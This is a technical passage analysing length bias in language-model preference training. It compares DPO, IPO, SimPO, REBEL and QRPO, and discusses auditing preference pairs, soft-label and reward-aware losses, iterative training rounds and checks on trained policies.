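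Suppose the chosen responses have an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, as in the preference dataset described earlier, and ArmoRM always scores the chosen one higher. Then both responses beat the reference response in 45% of pairs, and QRPO initially learns almost nothing from these. In another 46%, it makes only the rejected response less likely, and in the remaining 9% it makes both less likely. DPO would make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one in every pair.

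This changes which length gap matters. Suppose the simplified policy, which only decides when to stop, writes responses averaging 200 tokens, while the rejected responses in the training data average 220 tokens and the chosen ones 260. DPO compares the chosen responses with the rejected ones, so the policy learns to stop later. QRPO mainly lowers the probability of responses that lost to the reference response. If length doesn't affect which responses lose within the chosen and rejected groups, the losing responses average about 226 tokens. That is longer than the policy's own responses, so the policy learns to stop sooner.

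The two methods can therefore change length in opposite directions on the same data, for reasons unrelated to the size of score gaps. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it can't be a complete explanation, because the selected QRPO policy seems to have written fairly long answers.

### REBEL fits the conjecture better

REBEL used the actual score differences. Its selected policy had a beta of 0.000001, so small that REBEL's finite targets had almost no effect. The main remaining difference from DPO was the weighting by score gap, which is close to what the conjecture proposes.

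Near-ties probably don't explain the difference. Magpie-Air pairs the best of five responses with the worst, so a pair is nearly tied only when all five scored about the same. A more plausible explanation is that extra length often raises a response's score a little and occasionally lowers it a lot, but Matrenok and colleagues don't report how score gaps relate to length in their training pairs.

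The training objective, rather than the labels, may explain length bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe length bias on a policy's own responses as a structural weakness of DPO-like objectives, partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. They note that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward in 11 of the 12 settings in which Park and colleagues penalised length.

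REBEL and QRPO fit the same sum over tokens, so if that sum were enough to cause the slope, they should have shown it too. Their lines are flat, which is evidence against the structural explanation, provided that the slope is a good measure of length bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite experiments with beam search, which generates text by keeping several of the most probable partial responses (beams) at each step. With more than five beams, a DPO policy that summarised Reddit posts produced extremely long responses. PPO policies, which are trained on numerical scores, had the same problem, so this kind of failure doesn't require preference pairs.

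### Other differences between the policies

Llama on Magpie-Air is the only one of the four comparisons in which all the selected policies were trained on the same kind of data. Each was trained first to imitate the chosen responses and then on the dataset's pairs, but their other settings differed.

| Method | Beta | Learning rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 160 |
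| SimPO | 10 | 0.000001 | 160 |
| REBEL | 0.000001 | 0.0000003 | 764 |
| QRPO | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 160 |

The slopes in the plot depend on beta because the implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio. At these values, DPO's slope would be 10,000 times as steep as REBEL's even if the two policies had identical probabilities, so the slopes are comparable only on a common scale.

Matrenok and colleagues also report rank correlations, which don't depend on beta but do depend on scatter as well as slope. Suppose the log-ratio rises by 5 nats for each standard deviation of length. If the variation from other causes has a standard deviation of 5 nats, the linear correlation is 0.71, and if it has a standard deviation of 20 nats, the correlation is 0.24. A policy can therefore have a low correlation because its log-ratios vary widely between prompts.

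The slope also depends on how far a policy has moved from the reference model. REBEL trained for almost five times as many steps as the other three, but at a lower learning rate. The scheduled learning rates summed over all steps are nearly equal, at 0.000115 for REBEL and about 0.00012 for the others. Because the Adam optimiser rescales the gradients, these sums roughly indicate how much each policy could have changed. The actual distance also depends on whether successive updates pointed in the same direction, so the sums don't replace a measurement of the KL divergence.

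Selecting policies by length-controlled score is a smaller concern in the main comparison, because the policy selected for each of DPO, REBEL and QRPO also had the highest ordinary score on the validation prompts. For Llama on UltraFeedback, however, it changed the choice for QRPO. The policy with the highest ordinary score (0.1503) had a length-controlled score of 0.1505 and had trained on the model's own responses. The selected policy had an ordinary score of 0.1497 and a length-controlled score of 0.1517, and had trained on the dataset's responses.

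This is the policy with the 15.8-point gap between its two win rates. The rule apparently selected a verbose policy, although it was intended to discourage verbosity. The selected DPO, SimPO and REBEL policies were all trained on the model's own responses, so QRPO's unusual result may come from the data as much as from the method.

Finally, the researchers trained each configuration only once, so another training run could produce a different slope.

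### Tests with skewed preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested binary and numerical targets on data in which they controlled how often the longer response won. They first trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They used this model, which they called the oracle, to relabel all the pairs and later to judge the trained policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary, defined as having at least 10% more tokens, in 61% of pairs.

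They drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each from the relabelled data, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets. They trained policies on each set with DPO, IPO and distillation. For distillation, they trained a new reward model on the same 30,000 pairs and fitted the policy to the reward model's score differences with REBEL's squared loss. They measured how much each policy's average oracle score improved over that of the model it started from.

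Distillation beat both DPO and IPO by a statistically significant margin when the longer summary won at most half of the time, and also when it won more than 60% of the time. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers added no skew, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

The comparison with IPO is the most informative because IPO uses the same squared loss but gives every pair the same target. Fisch and colleagues also added a penalty to DPO that keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In a simplified analysis, this penalty gives the loss a finite optimum, but DPO with the penalty didn't match the results of distillation. Both comparisons suggest that finite targets alone aren't enough and that the information in the scores matters.

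But distillation also adds a reward model, which learns from all the pairs together and can reduce the effect of inconsistent labels. Training with IPO on preference pairs made from that model's scores might keep some of the improvement.

The experiment is also weak evidence about length itself, because Fisch and colleagues measured the oracle's score, and the oracle tends to score longer summaries higher. When the training labels favoured length, distillation could have scored best by producing longer summaries. Its reward model was also trained on the skewed labels without any correction for length, so the experiment doesn't test whether turning scores into preference pairs undoes such a correction.

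Another variant used five reward models, each trained on a subset in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. For each batch, the policy trained on the score differences from whichever model was closest to the policy's implicit rewards, plus a penalty for drift. This generally worked best when the training labels favoured shorter summaries. The reward model closest to the policy then often had the opposite bias, which may have offset the bias in the data. The benefit came from using reward models with different biases, so it isn't evidence that numerical targets help on their own.

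### Separating the label from the loss

Gao and colleagues left open whether REBEL would work as well with a loss other than squared loss, or with a preference model instead of a reward model. An experiment must combine each kind of target with each kind of loss to answer both questions at once.

Let d be the difference between the corrected scores of the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring response in a pair, and c the average of d over all pairs. As before, m is the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards. The table shows the four combinations and ordinary DPO. The last column shows the result of fitting length alone when the long response is better by 1 point on 80% of prompts and worse by 4 points on the rest. The long response's average advantage is then zero, and c is 1.6.

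| Target | Loss for one pair | Advantage the fit gives to the long response |
|---|---|---|
| Label, ordinary DPO | −log σ(m) | 1.39 |
| Label, logistic loss with a finite target | −σ(c) · log σ(m) − σ(−c) · log σ(−m) | 0.84 |
| Label, squared loss (IPO) | (c − m)² | 0.96 |
| Score difference, logistic loss | −σ(d) · log σ(m) − σ(−d) · log σ(−m) | 0.36 |
| Score difference, squared loss (REBEL) | (d − m)² | 0 |

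If length bias arises because preference labels leave out the score gaps, training on score differences instead should reduce it under both the squared and logistic losses. If the shape of the loss is responsible, the results from the two squared losses should resemble each other more than either resembles its logistic counterpart. Comparing these results with ordinary DPO shows how much the lack of a finite target adds to the bias.

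For small differences, the logistic loss with score differences is almost the same as the squared loss, apart from a constant factor. ArmoRM's scores often differ by only a few hundredths of a point, so the experiment might find no effect of the loss just because the scores are on such a small scale. Multiplying the scores and beta by the same factor would make the losses differ without changing the optimal policy.

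All five versions should start from the same model and use the same pairs. The comparison should use checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the reference model on new prompts, and each version needs several training runs. It should report both average length and the slope after subtracting the log-ratio's expected growth, because existing results show that the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

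The experiment also needs runs with uncorrected scores to test whether binarisation brings back a bias that a correction had removed. This is easy with ArmoRM, because setting its verbosity coefficients to zero switches off the correction. If the correction shortened responses by 40 tokens when the policy trained on score differences, but by only 10 when it trained on labels, binarisation would have cancelled three quarters of the correction's effect. Matrenok and colleagues used ArmoRM only with its correction, so we can't tell from their results whether the bias returned or whether the correction had little effect on those responses to begin with.

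For QRPO, a test that takes less compute may be possible, because Matrenok and colleagues already trained Llama policies on Magpie-Air with different numbers of reference responses and reported their average scores. More reference responses make the target less binary without changing the loss. If binary targets cause length bias, the bias should decrease as the number of reference responses grows.

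### How susceptible each method is

The table combines these results with the evidence on DPO, SimPO and IPO from earlier sections.

| Method | Susceptibility to length bias | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | High when labels favour longer responses, less clear when labels come from corrected scores | Park and colleagues' policies doubled the length of responses, but Jang and colleagues found an increase of only 5% with ArmoRM's labels | Strong for ordinary labels, moderate for labels from corrected scores |
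| SimPO | Mixed, with responses often shorter than DPO's but a similar slope | Length comparisons by several groups, and the slope measured by Matrenok and colleagues | Moderate for length, weak for the slope, which SimPO's loss doesn't optimise |
| IPO | Probably in the same direction as DPO, but limited by its finite target | Derivations and a few length comparisons with mixed results | Weak |
| REBEL | Lower in theory if the scores are well corrected | A small slope, but length contributed about as much to its ArmoRM score as to DPO's | Weak |
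| QRPO | Unclear | A small slope, but win rates that suggest long answers in two of four comparisons | Weak |

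## Building preference pairs that carry less length bias

A developer with a length-corrected reward model may still have to train on preference pairs, for example because the available training software supports only DPO. The developer can choose different pairs, change the loss, or do both. Which change helps depends on how length affects the labels, which the developer can check by auditing the pairs before training.

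### Auditing the pairs

The audit needs the scores and lengths of both responses in each pair. From these, the developer computes how often the chosen response is the longer one and how many tokens longer it is on average, first for all pairs and then separately for small, medium and large score gaps. It also helps to compute how much higher the longer response scores on average. Here is an invented audit of 10,000 pairs:

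| Score gap | Pairs | Chosen response is longer | Mean length gap, chosen minus rejected | Average score, longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.005 | 3,000 | 70% | +40 tokens | +0.0008 |
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 4,000 | 55% | +12 tokens | +0.0010 |
| Over 0.02 | 3,000 | 40% | −30 tokens | −0.0100 |
| All | 10,000 | 55% | +8 tokens | −0.0024 |

In the bottom row, binarisation has turned a slight penalty for length into a slight preference for it, even though the share is close to 50% and the gap is only eight tokens. The longer response wins most near-ties and loses most of the clear decisions, so it wins more often than it loses despite scoring lower on average. If the last column were positive in every row, the scores themselves would favour longer responses, and the developer would have to find out whether those responses are better before changing any pairs.

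Scoring the same pairs without the length correction shows how many labels it changed. If it changed only 2% of them, DPO can hardly benefit, however well the correction works on the scores.

### Matching and balancing lengths

Matching means pairing only responses of similar length, say within 10% of each other. For the simplified policy that only decides when to stop, the effects of two equally long responses cancel exactly, so the pair doesn't change the length of the policy's responses. Matching also weakens the quality signal, because two responses paired for length without regard to score differ by about 1.1 standard deviations in score on average, compared with 2.5 for the best and worst of six. A developer can make up for this by sampling more responses to each prompt.

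Balancing keeps pairs of unequal length but discards enough of them that the longer response wins half the time at each difference in length. In the 80/20 example, where the long response is slightly better on 80% of prompts and much worse on the rest, balancing discards three quarters of the pairs that the long response wins, or 60% of all pairs. The fit on length alone then gives the long response no advantage. Keeping every pair but giving the long response's wins a weight of 0.25 has the same effect, with a precision equivalent to 64% of the original pairs instead of 40%.

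Balancing doesn't change any labels, so a policy that can tell which prompts favor the long response still learns to write it for those prompts, even when it is better by only a tiny margin. Balancing can also go too far by removing the general preference for length even if longer responses are better more often. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data for their reward models, it worked on one of three datasets and left the model for another with accuracy near chance.

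### Dropping near-ties

Dropping pairs with small score gaps removes the comparisons whose outcome a residual length bias is most likely to determine. The threshold has to be several times the bias. In the earlier example with 70% close pairs and a bias of 0.005 points, the longer response wins 75% of comparisons. Dropping gaps below 0.01 lowers this only to 68% and keeps 36% of the pairs. Dropping gaps below 0.02 lowers it to 56% but keeps only 21%.

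In the 80/20 example, the same remedy backfires. The small gaps there are real improvements, so a threshold of 0.2 removes every pair that the long response wins. The remaining pairs all favour the short response, and DPO learns a strong preference for brevity. The developer should therefore run the audit before filtering and repeat it afterwards.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* gives some evidence on the size of the score gap. It drew 200 responses per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and selected seven: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those at the mean and one and two standard deviations on either side of it. It then trained four starting models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies. For a Llama 3 model, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean led to a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, compared with 34.6% for pairing responses two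 and one standard deviations above the mean. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of near-ties, because the rejected responses in the weaker set were also good, and DPO lowered their probability relative to the chosen ones.

Even when the gap is clear, the pairs must include responses with high true rewards, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). Without such responses, the data may not show which of the best responses is better. A filter that keeps mediocre responses paired with terrible ones would fail this requirement.

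### The shortest of the best

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a selection rule that uses length directly. In this method, a language model writes seven responses to each prompt and also acts as the judge. It scores each response on a five-point scale, and the average of eleven such judgments becomes the score. Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. The rule treats all responses that score at least

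S_max − ρ · (S_max − S_min)

as equally good and chooses the shortest of them. It treats those that score at most S_min + ρ · (S_max − S_min) as equally bad and rejects the longest. With scores from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ at 0.3, a 1,400-character response that scores 4.6 can replace a 1,900-character one that scores 4.8.

The rule needs no extra responses, only a suitable ρ, but it guarantees a score gap of only (1 − 2ρ) times the full range. At a ρ of 0.4, the gap can shrink to a fifth of that between the best and worst responses. In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 shortened answers by 12%. The plain win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A plain filter with a length limit of 2,500 had a lower length-controlled rate, 32.9%, and shortened answers by only 4%.

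This rule can overcorrect because it favours short responses at the top and disfavours long ones at the bottom, regardless of how biased the scores are. If the reward model already has a length correction, a small ρ may be enough, and the audit can show whether chosen responses have become systematically shorter than rejected ones.

### Avoiding the worst response

Developers can also reject a less extreme response. *Finding the Sweet Spot* recommends choosing the best of all the samples but rejecting the worst of only five. With 400 samples per prompt, this raised a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate to 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best and worst of all 400. Most of that gain makes up for damage from the extreme pairs, since the usual method with only five samples already reached 48.2% in the version that Meng and colleagues reported. Sampling 400 responses for each of UltraFeedback's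 roughly 61,000 prompts also means generating and scoring over 24 million responses.

For normally distributed scores, the worst of five responses lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, although the paper presents it as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below. The rule is therefore milder than described, which also limits the length gap. Under the earlier assumption of a 0.2 correlation between score and length, the best of 200 is expected to be about 165 tokens longer than the worst of 200, but only about 117 tokens longer than the worst of five. With five samples in total, the expected gap is 70 tokens, so taking more samples still widens it.

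There is a theoretical reason to avoid extreme quality gaps within pairs. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers want the largest possible gap and others the smallest. It derives that, if the chosen responses come from the reference model, DPO recovers the optimal policy when the rejected ones follow a particular distribution. For the KL-penalised objective, a short calculation gives that distribution as π_ref(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)), divided by its sum. If two responses' scores differ by 0.05, the better one is only about 5% less likely to be drawn as a rejected response, relative to how often the reference model produces each. Almost any ordinary sample could therefore serve as the rejected response, and length would matter only through the score. But each pair would carry very little information, so training would need many pairs.

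### Putting the gap back into the loss

A developer who has kept the scores can keep the pairs as they are and change the loss. One way is to use soft labels. Instead of treating the chosen response as the certain winner, the loss for a pair becomes

−c · log σ(m) − (1 − c) · log σ(−m),

where m is the margin between the implicit rewards and c is the probability that the chosen response is better. An early version of this idea, conservative DPO, uses the same c for every pair. If c is instead σ(d), where d is the difference between the two scores, this is the logistic loss on score differences from the previous section, and the target for m is d.

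Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use a margin that grows with the gap:

−log σ(m − α · f(d)),

where f is any increasing function and α sets the strength. They interpret σ(m − α · f(d)) as the probability that the chosen response wins by at least the offset when both implicit rewards have random noise. In their experiments on sentiment and toxicity, this loss usually gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than DPO. On summaries, where human ratings supplied the offsets, it had a higher average win rate.

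Reward-aware preference optimization, or RPO, makes the margin approximate the score gap. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, introduced it because DPO kept widening the margin even when the rejected response was only slightly worse, and so unlearned good responses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, generalise the loss to

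D[m ‖ η · d],

where D measures the distance between the margin and the target and η scales the scores. With the distance in the Nemotron report, a KL divergence between the two win probabilities, the loss differs from the soft-label loss with c = σ(η · d) only by a constant. With a squared distance, it is REBEL's loss. Ordinary DPO corresponds to an infinite score gap in every pair.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose two more losses in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. RDPO has the same form as a linear offset, and ML-RDPO adds (d − m)²/(2V) to the DPO loss, where a smaller V means more trust in the scores. They report that both had the highest average win rates in a comparison that included DPO, SimPO and RPO, but these rates don't show how response length changed.

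For each of these losses, the table shows the advantage that a fit on length alone gives the long response in the 80/20 example, first with the original score differences of +0.1 and −0.4 and then with all scores multiplied by ten. The correct advantage is zero.

| Loss | Original scores | Scores ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Soft labels, c = 0.9 for every pair | 1.05 | 1.05 |
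| Soft labels, c = σ(d), or RPO with KL distance and η = 1 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Linear offset, α = 1, or RDPO of equal strength | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Logarithmic offset, α = 1 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RPO with squared distance | 0 | 0 |

Only the squared distance restores zero at any scale, though soft labels based on the score gap come very close when differences are small. A constant soft label limits the margin but still counts narrow and clear wins equally.

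A linear offset makes the length effect slightly worse because, as Viano and colleagues derive, it amounts to adding the scores to the reward that the labels imply. In this example, the average score is the same for both lengths, so adding the scores can't cancel the labels' bias towards the long response. A logarithmic offset can help because it is negative for score differences below 1, which reduces the influence of narrow wins. But its effect depends on the units of the scores, and the effect nearly disappears when the scores are ten times as large.

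ArmoRM's score gaps are often so small that the soft label c is barely above 0.5. Raising η strengthens the labels but brings back some of the length effect. Lowering beta by the same factor gives the same policy when the fit is exact, without bringing back the length effect.

These methods help only if the scores are good, and keeping the score gaps doesn't guarantee a better policy. Sun and colleagues tested the losses using the same reward model to label the pairs and grade the results. They paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. The table shows win rates over the starting model on prompts from real chats.

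| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RPO with KL distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO with squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |

The 8B figures average three runs and have 95% confidence intervals of at most ±1.5 points, so the weak result for the squared distance isn't due to chance. RPO with the KL distance did about as well as DPO on the smaller model, which makes it the better first choice for someone who wants to reduce length bias without losing much performance. The experiment can't show whether length bias fell, because if the reward model scores longer responses higher, every method got credit for producing them.

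The Nemotron report doesn't settle this either. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 78.2% after one round of RPO following DPO, but that round also used more pairs and a looser quality filter. Human annotators found 20% of the final model's responses too long, compared with 26% for a version of GPT-4, but the report doesn't attribute the difference to RPO.

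### Labels that change during training

The loss functions above rely on the scores. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) takes a different approach to labels that are unreliable because the data contain few comparisons of the responses in question. It shows that a single comparison can mislead DPO, SimPO and several related methods. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is better by one point still loses 27% of the time, and a method that treats one recorded loss as reliable makes the model much less likely to produce that good response.

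Their dynamic labels start at 1, full trust in the recorded preference, and move during training towards the value at which the update would be zero. Let p be the share of comparisons that the first of two responses wins and m the current margin in its favour. With a beta of 1, that value is

(σ(m) − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

At each step, the label moves a fraction γ of the way there. For a pair with few comparisons, the policy learns slowly and the label catches up before the margin has moved far. For a pair with many comparisons, the policy learns quickly and the margin approaches what the data support. If training starts from a margin of zero, their equations imply a final margin of

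m = k · (p − σ(m)),

where k is the policy's learning speed on that pair divided by γ. With p at 0.8, the final margin is 0.03 when k is 0.1 and 1.31 when k is 100. Fitting the data exactly would give 1.39.

Dynamic labels protect against chance, but not against a consistent preference for length. Nearly every pair compares a longer response with a shorter one, so in the 80/20 example a policy that learns length as a general feature is trained on that comparison more than any other. Dynamic labels would let the policy keep almost the whole advantage of 1.39. They are also less useful when a reward model supplies the labels, since a fixed reward model gives a pair the same label every time.

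Rashidinejad and Tian combined dynamic labels with POWER, a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens as SimPO does and also trains the policy to imitate chosen responses. Adding the labels raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.0 to 3.6 points in four settings with Llama 3 models. The plain win rate rose by 1.3 to 2.9 points, so the gain doesn't seem to come from longer answers.

### Repeated rounds

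Many developers train in rounds. They sample new responses from the latest policy, score them, build new pairs, and train again with that policy as the reference model. A small length bias can build up across rounds, because the KL penalty in each round limits only the drift since the previous round.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.0001 points per token, lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 tokens, and each round reaches the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1. Average length then rises by 0.0001 × 150²/0.1, or about 22 tokens, per round. After four rounds, responses are 90 tokens longer on average, the same increase as one round at a beta of 0.025. Binary labels can make length grow faster, since DPO has no finite target to stop at.

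*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports average response lengths in characters on AlpacaEval 2 for two methods that train a Llama 3 model on its own judgments. Self-Rewarding trains it only to write better responses, while Meta-Rewarding also trains it to judge them. Both methods used the shortest-of-the-best rule, except in the last row, where ρ was zero in the fourth round.

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
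|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,943 | 1,943 |
| 1 | 1,983 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 1,940 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 1,967 | 2,064 |
| 4 | 2,005 | 2,003 |
| 4, without length control | 2,063 | 2,212 |

Without length control, one round lengthened the two methods' answers by 5% and 7%. At that rate, four rounds would lengthen them by 21% and 32%. With the control's strength, ρ, set to 0.1, Self-Rewarding's answers stayed near 2,000 characters in the fourth round, but Meta-Rewarding needed a ρ of 0.4.

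The judge can also get worse at telling responses apart. After two rounds of training as a judge, the average score the model gave a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. When scores cluster near the maximum, more pairs are nearly tied, so length can decide the preference in more of them.

Sun and colleagues saw a related failure in training that samples new responses continuously. They trained a policy on a reward model learned from preference pairs. The policy's responses kept scoring higher on that model, while their scores from the reward model that had labelled the pairs fell. A developer should therefore repeat the audit in every round and refit the length correction on the newest responses. Keeping the original reference model throughout would also limit the total drift.

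### Checking the trained model

The trained policy and the reference model should answer the same new prompts. The developer can then compare their average lengths, their length-controlled scores and the slope of the implicit reward after subtracting its expected growth. Average length isn't enough on its own, since Matrenok and colleagues' SimPO policies were short but still had a clear slope. The developer should also compare factual accuracy and expressed confidence, because a length penalty can harm both.

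A short control run helps show whether a change in response length comes from the pairs or the loss. The developer trains on the same pairs but chooses the preferred response in each by coin toss. The labels then contain no preference for length, so any consistent change in length must come from the loss or its settings. DPO's first update is zero on average in this run, whereas SimPO's target margin can make responses shorter.

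| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Padding the policy's responses raises their corrected scores | The reward model: refit its length correction on these responses |
| Padding doesn't raise scores, but longer responses win most pairs, usually by small margins | The pairs or the labels: balance the pairs or use soft labels based on the score gap |
| Length changes consistently even with coin-toss labels | The loss: check the target margin and how it treats the number of tokens |
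| Pairs are balanced and the coin-toss run leaves length alone, but responses still get longer | The strength of training: raise beta or stop earlier |
| Responses get shorter and less accurate | The correction: weaken the penalty or lower ρ |
| Length grows only in later rounds | The newest pairs: audit them and check the reward model on them |

Before trying to reduce response length, the developer should have people compare some of the longer responses with versions edited down to the reference model's usual length, without telling them which is which. If people prefer the full versions, the policy has probably learned to include something useful, and removing the extra length would make its responses worse.
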